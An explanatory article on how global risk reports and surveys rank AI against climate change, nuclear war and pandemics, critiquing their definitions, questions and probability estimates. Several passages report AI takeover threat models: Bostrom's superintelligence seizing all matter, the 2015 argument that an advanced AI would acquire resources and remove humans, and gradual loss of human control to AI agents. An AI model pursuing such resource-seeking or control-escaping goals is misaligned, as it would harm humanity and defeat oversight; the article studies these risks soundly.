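# How global risk reports rank AI against climate change, nuclear war and other threats

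## What it means to rank a global risk

Global risk reports compare dangers that could do harm across much of the world, including climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, companies and charities can use them to decide which dangers to address first. *The Risk Landscape Chart*, from the World Academy of Art and Science, lists 37 reports and 11 books that each cover several threats. Its editors found no agreed hierarchy of threats.

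Comparisons of AI with other global threats draw on three kinds of evidence: perception surveys, expert reports and numerical probability estimates. In a perception survey, a large group of people respond to a fixed list of risks. The World Economic Forum, the Geneva organisation behind the annual Davos meeting, runs one every year and publishes the results for leaders in business and government. In expert reports, invited experts explain each danger and how the world governs it. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body, publishes these for decision-makers and to stimulate public debate. Probability estimates are figures for the chance of a disaster within a stated period. Existential-risk scholars and practised forecasters produce them, and other researchers and charitable funders read them.

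The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2023) presents the survey and the expert report as complementary, on the grounds that perception drives collective action and closer study of the risks guides long-term strategy. This division seems fair, though a survey can accurately measure opinions that are wrong about the danger.

### Three definitions

Three terms recur in this literature, and they differ mostly in how severe the harm must be. The broadest is *global risk*. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) applies it to any possible event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". Economic loss alone is therefore enough, though the Forum sets no numerical threshold for "significant".

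*Global catastrophic risk* is narrower and has no settled definition, as the Foundation acknowledges in *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks*. The Foundation describes it by severity (a threat to lives, means of subsistence or the basic foundations of societies) and scale (many millions of people, perhaps billions). Its 2016 report, as quoted by ScienceAlert, did set a threshold of deaths of about a tenth of the world's population, or a comparable impact.

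*Existential risk* has the strictest definition of the three. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect them). In this scheme, a disaster is existential only if it is global and humanity could not recover from it. Other global disasters, however horrible, are "endurable".

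The three definitions classify the 1918 influenza differently. It killed as many as one person in twenty, according to a HuffPost article on the Foundation's 2016 report. A pandemic that deadly is a global risk in the Forum's sense, but it reaches only half the one-in-ten threshold, unless one argues that its other effects made up the difference. It was not an existential disaster, because humanity recovered. The Black Death meets the threshold, or very nearly. The same article puts its toll at about one in six of the world's people, while the EA Forum's *Global catastrophic risk*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, puts it at about 10%. It had no obvious effect on humanity's long-term potential, so it doesn't meet Bostrom's definition either. A deep worldwide recession meets only the Forum's definition. Bostrom also excludes a limited nuclear exchange,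 and gives a war between India and Pakistan as an example.

Each definition almost fits inside the next, but the word "potential" creates exceptions. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, include a long-lasting global dictatorship among the outcomes that scholars judge to be as grave as extinction. Such a regime could in principle take power without killing a tenth of humanity. The word also makes existential risk broader than extinction risk, although writers often use the terms interchangeably. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that existential risk includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias as well as extinction.

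### Five choices behind a ranking

Ranking global risks requires choosing which risks to include, what to ask about them, what period to cover, whom to ask, and how to combine the answers into one result. Each of these choices can change the order even if the dangers stay the same.

A report must choose which risks to include before it can rank them, and that choice affects the result. The Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015) left out tsunamis and chemical pollution because their impact is limited, and population growth because its harm arrives through other risks already on the list. It left out nearby gamma-ray bursts, which are violent explosions of stars, because nobody can do anything useful about them, so a risk's absence from the list doesn't necessarily mean it is small.

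How a report divides risks into entries matters just as much. The World Economic Forum's 33 risks include extreme weather events, critical change to Earth systems, and others that overlap with climate change, but no entry called "climate change". Nuclear weapons share an entry with biological and chemical weapons and with accidents at power plants. AI has its own entry, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies", but misinformation and cyber insecurity are separate, so a respondent who fears AI-written propaganda has to decide which entry covers it. The Foundation faces the same problem with synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms. Its 2022 report points out that this could be a risk in its own right, an added danger in biological warfare, or a possible source of pandemics.

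Next comes the question. Suppose there are three threats, all invented, in a world of eight billion people:

| Threat | Chance of happening | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| B | 1% | 1 billion | 10 million |
| C | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million |

A threat's expected deaths are its chance of happening multiplied by its death toll. In the table, A is the most likely threat, and B has the highest expected deaths, with C not far behind. C is the most likely to end the human species, since it is the only one of the three that would kill everyone. A person using these same figures could truthfully call any of the three "the biggest risk", depending on which of these measures they meant.

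The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2018* (2018) gives the formula behind the last column, "Level of risk = probability x impact". The Foundation also points out that a simple count of the dead understates the loss from extinction, because killing all of humanity, unlike killing 99%, prevents any later generation from being born. It estimates that at least 2,000 billion more people would live if humanity lasted only another 10,000 years at its present size. Including those people raises C's expected loss in the table from 8 million lives to about 2 billion, some 200 times B's.

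This step assumes that lives in the far future should count as much as present ones, and that humanity would recover from B. On the first assumption, Bostrom noted that the harm depends on how heavily, if at all, one discounts future benefits. On the second, GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, described the view that civilisation would eventually recover from anything short of extinction. On that view, preventing extinction is overwhelmingly more important than preventing lesser catastrophes. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, chose to work on preventing both. In the table, B would carry a larger existential risk than C if a disaster that killed a billion people had more than a one-in-ten chance of leading to permanent collapse, but nobody has good evidence on how likely that is.

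A survey question can also leave it unclear whether respondents should consider how likely a risk is. The Forum asks them for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk. Respondents who read this as "how bad would it be?" will put C at the top, but those who also weigh the odds may not.

The time horizon also affects the ranking, though less visibly. If the figures in the table cover the next ten years, B is no longer a danger after that, and C stays at 0.1% in every decade, then over a century the chance of C rises to about 1%. Its expected deaths rise to about 80 million, while B's stay at 10 million. B therefore ranks above C over ten years but below it over a century. Short horizons favour dangers that are already visible. The Foundation similarly argues in its 2022 report that AI may not look like an immediate concern, but that a hundred years ago nobody knew of nuclear weapons or climate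 change as threats either.

A ranking also depends on who answers. Organisations tend to look for risks that fall within their own business. The World Academy of Art and Science found that financial institutions concentrate on their portfolios, insurers on new kinds of liability, intelligence agencies on security and development organisations on human welfare. Past cases can correct this tendency for recessions or floods, but there are none for human extinction. Bostrom therefore treats the probability of extinction as "the best current subjective estimate", a degree of belief that reflects what people know at the time. On this view, the first atomic bomb test was an existential risk because some of those involved worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know that it could not. Subjective estimates vary from person to person, so the choice of respondents affects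 the result more for extinction than for floods.

The last step is to combine the answers. The Forum takes a simple average of its respondents' severity scores. The Foundation's editors use historical evidence and scientific data, rather than votes or scores, to decide which risks to include. Anyone who collects probabilities from a group has to choose between the average and the median (the middle answer), and the two can differ by a large factor when the probabilities are very small. For example, the 0.1% for threat C might be the average of ten estimates, nine of 0.01% and one of 0.91%. The median is then 0.01%, which reduces C's expected deaths from 8 million to 800,000. Neither method can determine whether the lone dissenter is mistaken or is the only person who has understood the problem.

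### Direct causes and risk factors

The table treats each threat as a separate event with its own death toll, but a threat can also be a risk factor, which makes another catastrophe more likely or more severe instead of doing the damage directly. The EA Forum entry uses the term "existential risk factor" for a catastrophe that would not itself destroy humanity's future but raises the chance that something else will. Its example is climate change that increases political tension and so hastens a nuclear or biological war.

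Climate change can also do great harm directly. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), warming of more than 3°C would bring sea-level rise, crop failures and extreme heat that would make whole regions uninhabitable. In the same volume, Fatima Denton and Johan Rockström, who co-chair a scientific body called the Earth Commission, also treat the decline of natural systems as a factor that makes disease, displacement and conflict more likely. The World Economic Forum settles by definition whether climate change is a risk or a factor. Its appendix classes climate change as a "structural force", a long-term shift that can alter the speed and spread of global risks but is not a risk itself. It puts "technological acceleration" in the same class.

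The two roles are further apart for AI, which could cause a catastrophe by itself or make another kind of catastrophe more likely. Bostrom's 2002 paper illustrates the direct role with a short scenario in which people build a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human intellect, and ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A horizon scan by Dal Prá and colleagues (2024), described in the literature review *What could go wrong?*, illustrates the indirect role. For the scan, 32 scientists looked for neglected dangers, and one they chose was the integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems. Faster decisions with less human oversight, along with new openings for cyberattack, could lead to an accidental launch.

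Some reports leave both climate change and AI off their main list of hazards. Stauffer and colleagues (2023), in a report for the United Nations disaster-risk office that the same review covers, identified ten hazards that could escalate into global catastrophe, including nuclear weapons and deadly pandemics. The ten exclude climate change, which the report treats as an amplifier of many hazards, and AI, which it treats as a transformative process that cuts across them. Their absence from the list does not mean that the United Nations office was unconcerned about them.

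Factors can contribute to extinction at different stages. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three: a disaster starts to cause damage, it grows to global scale, and it reaches everyone. AI in a nuclear launch system would act at the first stage, while damaged farmland might matter most at the last, when the survivors of some other disaster need to eat. Critics of hazard-by-hazard lists, whose work Jehn and colleagues review, want analysts to divide risk differently, into the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and their response. The Global Challenges Foundation had already conceded part of this in 2015, when it wrote that none of its twelve risks was likely to lead directly to an "infinite impact", its term for the end of civilisation or of human life. It feared that any of them could destabilise social and ecological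 systems enough for that to follow.

Anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide where to count deaths that involve two threats. Suppose threat B is a nuclear war, and its chance would be 0.6% instead of 1% without AI in the command systems. AI then accounts for 4 million of the 10 million expected deaths. A ranker can defensibly count those 4 million under nuclear war, under AI, or under both, but counting them under both makes the entries add up to more than the total expected deaths.

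## The World Economic Forum's survey: AI's place from 2024 to 2026

The World Economic Forum lets respondents decide how to divide harm between AI and other threats. In its annual Global Risks Perception Survey, AI ranks near the bottom of the list of risks for the next two years and near the top for the next ten.

### How the survey works

The World Economic Forum recruits respondents through its own network of people in business, universities, governments, international organisations and civil society. For the 2026 report, it collected answers between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and used 1,302, after removing apparent duplicates, questionnaires completed in under two minutes and those containing only personal details. Of these 1,302 respondents, 1,105 scored the severity of at least one risk, so about 15% of the sample did not contribute to the main rankings.

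Business supplied 38% of the sample, academia 24%, civil society 13%, and governments and international organisations 10% each. About 37% of respondents lived in Europe and 19% in Northern America, compared with 7% in Southern Asia and 6% in sub-Saharan Africa. Three in five were men. The Forum gives every respondent equal weight, so the results describe its respondents, not the world's population or even its experts. The mix of respondents can affect the rankings considerably. Respondents under 30, who made up 11% of the sample, ranked biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards tenth among risks over the next ten years, while the whole sample ranked them twentieth.

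In the main question, respondents score the severity of each of the 33 risks from 1 (low) to 7 (high), over two years and over ten. They are supposed to consider the effect on populations, the economy or environmental resources worldwide. The scores aren't defined in deaths or dollars, so two people who expect the same harm may score it differently. The Forum then ranks the risks by their average score, which it calls the severity score.

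In a separate question, respondents choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in the coming year. The Forum ranks these risks by counting votes instead of averaging scores. For 2026, geoeconomic confrontation (sanctions, tariffs and similar measures) came first with 18% of the votes, armed conflict came second with 14%, and AI came eighth with 4%.

### AI's rank in three editions

AI first had its own entry in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024). Until then, the survey combined it with quantum computing, biotechnology and geoengineering under "frontier technologies". The table compares five entries in that edition, *The Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) and the 2026 report. Rank 1 is the most severe. The list had 34 entries in 2024 and 33 in the later editions.

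| Entry | 2 years: 2024 | 2 years: 2025 | 2 years: 2026 | 10 years: 2024 | 10 years: 2025 | 10 years: 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 29 | 31 | 30 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Extreme weather events | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| State-based armed conflict | 5 | 3 | 5 | below 10 | below 10 | 12 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 31 | 23 | 28 | 26 | below 10 | 20 |

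In the 2026 report, AI's severity score was 3.50 over two years and 5.28 over ten, and no other risk rose as many places between the two horizons. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI may rank low over two years because respondents see its harms as still distant, or because they see them as part of more current risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. If the second explanation is right, AI's rank could understate how worried respondents are about its harms in the next two years. We can't tell from the severity scores alone which explanation is right.

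Ranks also make small differences look large. In the ten-year ranking, AI is fifth with a score of 5.28 and geoeconomic confrontation is nineteenth with 4.57, so fourteen places cover 0.71 points, or about 0.05 points per place on average. Individual scores for AI have a standard deviation of roughly 1.6, which in a random sample of 1,100 people would give the average a standard error (its typical chance variation) of about 0.05, enough to move a risk by a place or so. AI's rise from sixth to fifth is therefore too small to show that concern has grown, but the gap between its two-year and ten-year scores is far too large to be due to chance.

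AI moved by no more than two places on either list across the three editions. Other entries moved much more, often as the news changed. Geoeconomic confrontation rose from ninth to first on the two-year list between the 2025 and 2026 reports, after a year of uncertainty over trade policy.

Respondents to the latest survey gave geoeconomic confrontation a lower score over ten years than over two. The total harm cannot be smaller over ten years, because that period includes the first two. Some respondents seem to have rated how bad the problem would be by 2036 rather than the total harm it would do up to then. The Forum encourages this reading when it calls extreme weather "the top risk for 2036".

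### The 2024 headline about AI and misinformation

In the 2024 report's two-year ranking, misinformation and disinformation came first, and the entry for AI itself came 29th. The top entry covered misinformation and disinformation of any origin, including false stories that people write and spread without AI. The ranking therefore did not show that AI-driven misinformation was the world's biggest short-term risk, although this was a popular summary of the report.

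The phrase "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" appeared in the survey's question about crises in the coming year, as one of 20 options from which respondents could choose up to five. Extreme weather came first, with two-thirds of respondents choosing it, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2024).

The Forum's own publicity helped to merge the two results. *These are the biggest global risks we face in 2024 and beyond* (Heading, 2024), an article on the Forum's website, attributed growing concern about misinformation largely to AI's potential to flood information systems with false narratives. It connected this to elections in 2024 and 2025 in which more than three billion people were due to vote. Many respondents may well have had this in mind, and the survey did ask anyone who gave a risk the top score of 7 to identify their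 particular concerns. But this is an interpretation of the ranking, because the severity question did not ask about AI's share of the problem. Insurance Business' *Global risks "stretching the world's adaptive capacity to its limit," WEF warns* (2024) reported that the Forum's managing director, Saadia Zahidi, drew attention at the launch to AI as a risk that ranked relatively low over a two-year horizon.

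Even without the confusion over AI, ranking misinformation above armed conflict looks wrong as a measure of direct harm, because misinformation rarely kills people directly and wars do so every day. The best defence of the ranking is that misinformation is a risk factor. The World Economic Forum argued in 2025 that it amplifies other leading risks, from armed conflict to extreme weather. A respondent who counts these indirect effects could reasonably give misinformation a high score, although the same harm may also raise the score for armed conflict.

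The elections are a partial test of the fear about AI. In its 2026 report, the World Economic Forum described deepfakes (digitally altered or fabricated video, images and audio) as "still a relatively new phenomenon" in the 2024 elections, so by its own account its 2024 warning came before they were in wide use. It said they had since begun to proliferate and to have more influence on politics, and listed recent elections in seven countries, including the United States, India and Argentina, where fabricated content had circulated on social media. This shows that deepfakes reached voters, but not that they changed any result. The Forum also cited research in which 87% of people in the United Kingdom were concerned about deepfakes affecting elections, which is evidence of worry rather than of an effect.

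The Forum can reply that its survey records perceptions. Zahidi writes in the preface to the 2026 edition that the report "does not offer predictions" and describes a range of possible futures. This is a good answer to anyone who reads the ranking as a forecast of which disaster will happen, but a less convincing defence of the survey responses, because estimating a risk's likely impact over two years is forecasting. The Forum has also compared old responses with later events. In 2025 it noted that respondents two years earlier had "overlooked" armed conflict as a leading two-year risk. By 2025, armed conflict was the top choice for a crisis that year, with 23% of the votes.

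### What the average hides

Suppose 100 people score two risks. All of them give the first a 4, while 50 give the second a 1 and 50 give it a 7. Both risks average 4, so they would share a rank, even though everyone thinks the first is moderate and the group is split evenly between thinking the second is negligible and thinking it is extremely severe.

Opinions on the risk from AI vary widely. In the World Economic Forum's latest survey, about 28% of respondents rated AI's severity over the next ten years at 7, the highest score, while about 16% rated it 3 or lower. Over the next two years, about 70% rated it 2, 3 or 4, and about 5% rated it 7.

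Such a minority can raise a risk's rank more in a vote than in an average. Only about 50 people, or 4% of respondents, chose AI as the most likely crisis of 2026, but that put it eighth, ahead of cyber insecurity and inequality. Both ranked more than 20 places above AI on the two-year severity list, which averages everyone's scores.

The Forum's separate Executive Opinion Survey also counts choices. It asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to pick the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI ranked first in three countries and in the top five in 20, whereas it ranked 30th over two years in the main survey. The two surveys also differ in their respondents and questions, so the method of counting can't be the only reason for the contrast.

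### How the categories shape the result

Climate change has no single entry in the survey, so respondents who can choose only one risk split the climate vote among several entries. For 2026, extreme weather received 8%, critical change to Earth systems 2%, natural resource shortages 2%, and biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse 1%. Together they received about 13%, almost as much as armed conflict, which ranked second. A single entry covering all four might also have attracted other voters.

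Severity scores work differently, because a high score for one entry doesn't lower another's, so dividing a subject into several entries can give it more places on the list. Environmental entries fill half of the ten-year top ten in the 2026 report, including the first three places. This shows that respondents were very concerned about the environment, but not that they considered it five times as serious as AI, which has one entry.

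The list also used to include failure to mitigate climate change and failure to adapt to it. The Forum removed both for the 2024 edition because it wanted the list to cover risks themselves, not failures to act on them. The United Nations' 2026 Global Risk Report, a survey of 1,300 people across 155 countries, did include "climate change inaction", which ranked first among 28 risks.

The entry for AI covers any negative consequence of advances in AI, intended or not, for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies, so one respondent might be thinking of lost office jobs and another of machines that escape human control. Some of these harms also fit other entries on the list. For example, the World Economic Forum's definition of "lack of economic opportunity or unemployment" includes people who lose work to automation.

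The shared entry for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers creates a more serious problem. A respondent who thinks a nuclear war deserves a 7 and an accident at a chemical plant a 2 can give only one number, and the survey has no rule for choosing it. The respondent could also count a nuclear war under armed conflict.

The entry came 28th in the two-year ranking, one place above shortages of talent and labour and 16 places below online harms such as cyberbullying. Hardly anyone can believe that a nuclear war would do less damage than cyberbullying. Respondents must be lowering their scores because they think a nuclear war is unlikely, or else picturing a much smaller event, so the score does not measure how bad the worst case would be. The same applies to AI. A respondent who thought AI had a small chance of killing everyone might still give it a low score.

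### The worries behind AI's ten-year rank

The 2026 report has a chapter, "AI at large", on how AI could do serious harm over the next decade. In it, the World Economic Forum supplements the survey with published research, and the wider report also draws on interviews and workshops with experts. The chapter therefore gives plausible reasons for AI's fifth place, but respondents may have had different ones.

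The chapter begins with jobs, and the estimates it cites disagree on whether employment will rise or fall. One is a net gain of 78 million jobs worldwide by 2030, with 170 million created and 92 million lost. Another is that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The Forum's negative scenario depends partly on new kinds of work arriving much later than the losses. Productivity and unemployment would then rise together, with most of the gains going to highly skilled workers and the owners of capital. Governments with large debts would have less money to help everyone else. The Forum expects a stronger political reaction if the losses reach managers and professionals, who have more political influence and expect more security.

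The main danger of military AI is speed. In the Forum's example, an automated early-warning system mistakes a missile test for an attack. Its response triggers an adversary's AI system, and a conflict begins before any leader has time to decide. Keeping a human in the chain of command helps but doesn't remove the danger. People under pressure may trust a machine too much, and an enemy could use AI to fabricate orders or battlefield footage. Governments also have a reason to deploy these systems before testing them properly, since each fears its rivals will do so first. The Forum considers the problem especially serious because some countries are starting to use AI in parts of nuclear command and control.

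The Forum calls loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies". It mainly describes a gradual loss, in which AI agents and robots take over more of the work that people now do, and human influence over the economy, culture and government declines. This would not require a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Control could also be lost faster if companies use AI agents to develop further AI agents, because the companies may stop understanding their own systems and regulators would have less time to catch up.

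The chapter does not discuss human extinction. Elsewhere in the report, the Forum refers to the "existential nature" of environmental risks, using "existential" much more loosely than Bostrom does. AI's fifth place is therefore compatible with almost any view about whether AI could end humanity.

### A different result from AXA

AI ranks higher in a comparable yearly survey by the insurer AXA and the polling company Ipsos. According to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), experts ranked AI and big data first among emerging risks, ahead of climate change, for the first time in the survey's 13 editions. The category had been fourth in 2025. Among the general public, climate change stayed first and AI rose from seventh to second. Of the experts who put AI among their top risks, 54% considered it rapidly emerging, and only 9% thought public authorities were well prepared for it.

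AXA's ranking is not directly comparable with the Forum's. It covers emerging risks, which may favour newer dangers, and it combines AI with big data while giving climate change a single entry. It is also more recent: AXA published its results in October 2026, while the Forum's latest edition, published on 14 January 2026, used answers from August and September 2025. Concern about AI may have grown in between, as it did among AXA's respondents, but any increase would not appear in the Forum's results until its next edition.

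## Reports written by invited experts: the Global Challenges Foundation since 2015

The investor László Szombatfalvy founded the Global Challenges Foundation in Sweden in 2012. In its reports, a few named specialists explain how each danger could arise, so readers can follow the reasoning behind a claim about AI, which they cannot do with an average of survey scores. In 2015 the foundation described the World Economic Forum's surveys as studies of "risk perception" rather than risk assessment, because respondents scored risks without a clear definition of probability or impact. It also noted that ten years of Forum reports had paid little or no attention to unlikely but very severe dangers, including AI.

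The Foundation also has the political aim of improving global governance. In the summary of its 2015 report, it argues that the world's largest problems "appear insurmountable without an international body with decision-making mandate". Its reports therefore cover how a disaster could happen, which institutions are supposed to prevent it, and where those institutions fall short. The 2015 list includes "future bad global governance" as a risk in its own right.

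### How the 2015 report chose twelve risks

The main authors were Dennis Pamlin, who managed the Foundation's work on global risks, and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They began with a literature review, led by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The reviewers found 40 publications that surveyed several global dangers, obtained 22 of them, and counted the dangers each one mentioned. They added ten Forum reports, counted as a single publication. Climate change appeared 21 times, nuclear war 18 times and AI 11 times. Of 19 organisations that worked on several global dangers, 13 covered climate change, 13 nuclear war and five AI. These counts show how much attention each danger received rather than how serious it is.

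A risk then had to pass two tests. Published research had to indicate that it could end civilisation, and people had to be able to reduce its likelihood or its damage. In January 2014, Pamlin and Armstrong took the resulting list to two workshops, one with risk experts in Oxford and one with financial experts in London. The participants removed nothing and added a twelfth risk, "global system collapse", meaning a breakdown of the world's economic and political systems. They added it although little research had yet tested how bad it could be, and different participants might have left it out.

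The report groups its twelve risks by type and does not rank them. It starts with five current risks, such as climate change and nuclear war, followed by asteroids and supervolcanoes, four "emerging" risks, and finally bad governance. AI is one of the emerging risks and is tenth on the list.

### What "infinite impact" means

At worst, each of the twelve risks could have what the Global Challenges Foundation calls an "infinite impact", meaning that civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and never recovers, or that all human life ends. Bostrom's idea of existential risk inspired the term, but Pamlin and Armstrong wanted a narrower category for policymakers, limited to risks that people can do something about.

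They used "infinite" figuratively, to mean that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when the loss includes every future generation. The usual formula multiplies probability by impact. If the impact is infinite, the product is infinite for any probability above zero, so the formula can't rank a one-in-ten risk above a one-in-a-million risk.

The report also gave a finite figure for readers who needed one. It assumed that humanity would last another 50 million years, with six billion people alive at a time and each living for 100 years, which makes 3 quadrillion future people. At $28 million per life, a high estimate from earlier work on catastrophes, losing them would cost more than $80 sextillion (an 8 followed by 22 zeros). A finite cost makes it possible to rank the risks again, but they all have the same worst-case cost, so their order depends entirely on their probabilities.

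The report also defines an "infinite impact threshold", the level of damage that could set off a chain of events leading to collapse and then to an infinite impact. Experts tentatively suggested setting it at the quick death of two billion people. Elsewhere in the report, the test is two billion people "negatively affected", a far lower bar that a bad enough recession might meet.

### The 2015 probabilities

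Pamlin and Armstrong gathered existing estimates and chose what they considered the best current figure for each risk. The table gives the chance of reaching the threshold and of an infinite impact. They found no estimates for global system collapse or bad governance, and only a threshold estimate (0.5%) for ecological catastrophe.

| Risk | Period | Threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|---|
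| Artificial intelligence | 100 years | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Unknown consequences | 100 years | 5% | 0.1% |
| Extreme climate change | 200 years | 5% | 0.01% |
| Synthetic biology | 100 years | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 100 years | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 100 years | 5% | 0.005% |
| Major asteroid impact | 100 years | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
| Global pandemic | 100 years | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcano | 100 years | 0.002% | 0.00003% |

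The evidence behind these figures varies greatly. Astronomers can calculate the odds of an asteroid strike from plentiful, good data, whereas the Global Challenges Foundation described the AI figures as "guesstimates by interested experts". It called all the numbers placeholders and warned that some could change by orders of magnitude. It published them anyway, arguing that planners without an estimate often act as though the probability were zero. This is a reasonable defence, but placeholders in a table look much like measurements, and readers tend to remember the numbers and forget the warnings.

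The climate estimate of 0.01% covers two centuries because greenhouse gases take so long to do their full damage. Quoting it as the risk over one century is therefore wrong, and so is concluding that climate change is twice as dangerous as nuclear war. Halving the figure assumes that the danger is spread evenly, when much of it probably comes late.

The gap between the two columns shows how likely the authors thought recovery was. A 5% chance of a threshold-level nuclear war and a 0.005% chance of an infinite impact imply that about one such war in 1,000 would end civilisation for good. For climate change the figure is one in 500. For pandemics it is one in 50,000, because disease leaves infrastructure and most of the natural world intact.

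The two columns are identical for AI. The authors thought that an AI able to kill billions of people could probably kill everyone. In their view, an extremely intelligent system would try to increase its intelligence and acquire resources whatever its original goal was. Unless that goal included human survival, the system would have a reason to build a world without people. AI would therefore be unusual in being more likely to cause extinction than a lesser disaster. This argument is hard to reconcile with the authors' general claim that none of the twelve risks was likely to cause an infinite impact directly.

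The 0–10% range is wide enough to place AI anywhere from last to first in the table. At 10%, AI is 2,000 times as likely as nuclear war to end civilisation, and more than 70 times as likely as all the other risks with figures combined. Even 0.2% would put it first. The midpoint of 5% is not a sensible best guess, because the authors described the possibility as almost "all or nothing": either nobody can build such a machine, or somebody builds one and people quickly lose control of it. The range mostly reflects their uncertainty about which of these is true.

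Pamlin and Armstrong were candid about where their range for AI came from. The endnote cites a 2008 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, and a 2013 blog post with its comments. They noted that a small group had made all the existing estimates and that many of its members had "a passion for AI". The range also reflects the state of AI in 2015, when they wrote that nobody could simulate even a simple version of it, so there was hardly any data to work from.

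### The 2016 edition and the car-crash claim

Researchers at the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute wrote the next report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016). It set out how likely various disasters were, how they affect one another and who should act on them. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, the researchers listed natural pandemics, engineered pandemics and nuclear war among the most serious and likely threats of the next five years. They wrote that "in the longer run, artificial intelligence could cause massive disruption". IFLScience reported that they separated dangers that could strike at any time from those that were unlikely now but might grow.

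Gizmodo presented the report as a ranking by probability, with AI behind nuclear war and pandemics. If it is a ranking, it covers the next five years, while the 2015 figures covered a century. AI could therefore rank below pandemics in this report and possibly first in the 2015 one without anyone having changed their mind.

The 2016 edition became best known for a claim about car crashes. In *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, Geier (2016) told Fortune readers that they were more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a car accident. An American's chance of dying in a crash is 1 in 9,395 each year, or about 1 in 120 over a lifetime. Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained* described the chance of dying in a crash as "at least 9.5 times lower" than the chance of dying in an extinction event.

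*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) traced the extinction figure in the comparison to the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change. The review had assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction, rather than estimating it, as a model input for discussing how much weight to give future generations. The 2016 report said the review had "suggested" this chance, then called it an "estimate" in a full-page pull quote. The quote added that, if the estimate was correct, a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. The Atlantic built an article around the comparison in April 2016, and other outlets picked it up.

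The arithmetic is sound if one grants the assumption. The yearly chance of surviving is 99.9%, so the chance of extinction at some point in a century is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%.

This probability is about 70 times the combined chance of an infinite impact from all the risks other than AI in the Foundation's 2015 table. The two reports are compatible only if the probability for AI is near the top of its 0–10% range, or if some risk missing from the table is very large. Neither report includes an argument for either possibility.

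A critic on the blogging site Tumblr pointed out the error within days. According to Sandman, who specialises in risk communication, the Global Priorities Project published an erratum that accepted the criticism and linked to it. The Atlantic rewrote its article and added a correction, but the correction gave the yearly chance as .01, ten times too high. Sandman thought the report's main argument survived, because people take precautions against car crashes even though crashes are unlikely. That is true, but the argument holds only if the risk of extinction is more than negligible, and an assumed number can't establish that.

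### From AI in general to AI in the military

The Foundation's 2020 and 2021 editions each had a separate chapter on AI. The most recent edition, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, came out on 15 December 2025 and has a narrower subject. The Foundation chose five risks for it: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids and "artificial intelligence (AI) in military decision-making".

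Denise Garcia, a professor at Northeastern University, wrote the AI chapter. Her main subject is decision support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. Armed forces adopt them to reduce uncertainty on the battlefield, but Garcia argues that they also create it. A system can behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training data, and an enemy can feed it misleading inputs. Users often can't see how it reached a recommendation, and they have less time to question it because each side speeds up its decisions to keep pace with the other.

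Garcia considers nuclear command the most serious case. Deterrence depends partly on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. AI that improves intelligence analysis or missile defence could weaken that confidence, and a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early. Like others, she also warns of false alarms and cyberattacks.

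These mechanisms are plausible, but the chapter gives no probabilities for them. Garcia calls machine learning systems "inherently unreliable", but unreliability alone does not show that they make war more likely. Human officers also misread signals and panic, so the important comparison is between a command system with AI and the same system without it. Garcia notes that supporters expect AI to improve targeting and reduce casualties.

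On governance, she writes that United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have gone on since 2017 without a binding agreement because they work by consensus, so any major military power can block the result. The General Assembly can act with a two-thirds majority, but the most important countries might ignore the outcome. In November 2024, 165 states voted for a resolution on military AI and two voted against. More than 50 states have endorsed a separate political declaration on responsible use, which carries no penalty for breaking it. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, there is no shared framework for assessing the risks.

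The narrower scope leaves out most of what made AI stand out in 2015. Garcia worries about wars that escalate too fast for people to control, but her chapter on armed forces does not cover mass unemployment, AI-written propaganda, the use of AI to design pathogens or civilian AI systems that escape their developers. The foundation may have chosen this focus partly because the topic suits its aim of getting governments to cooperate.

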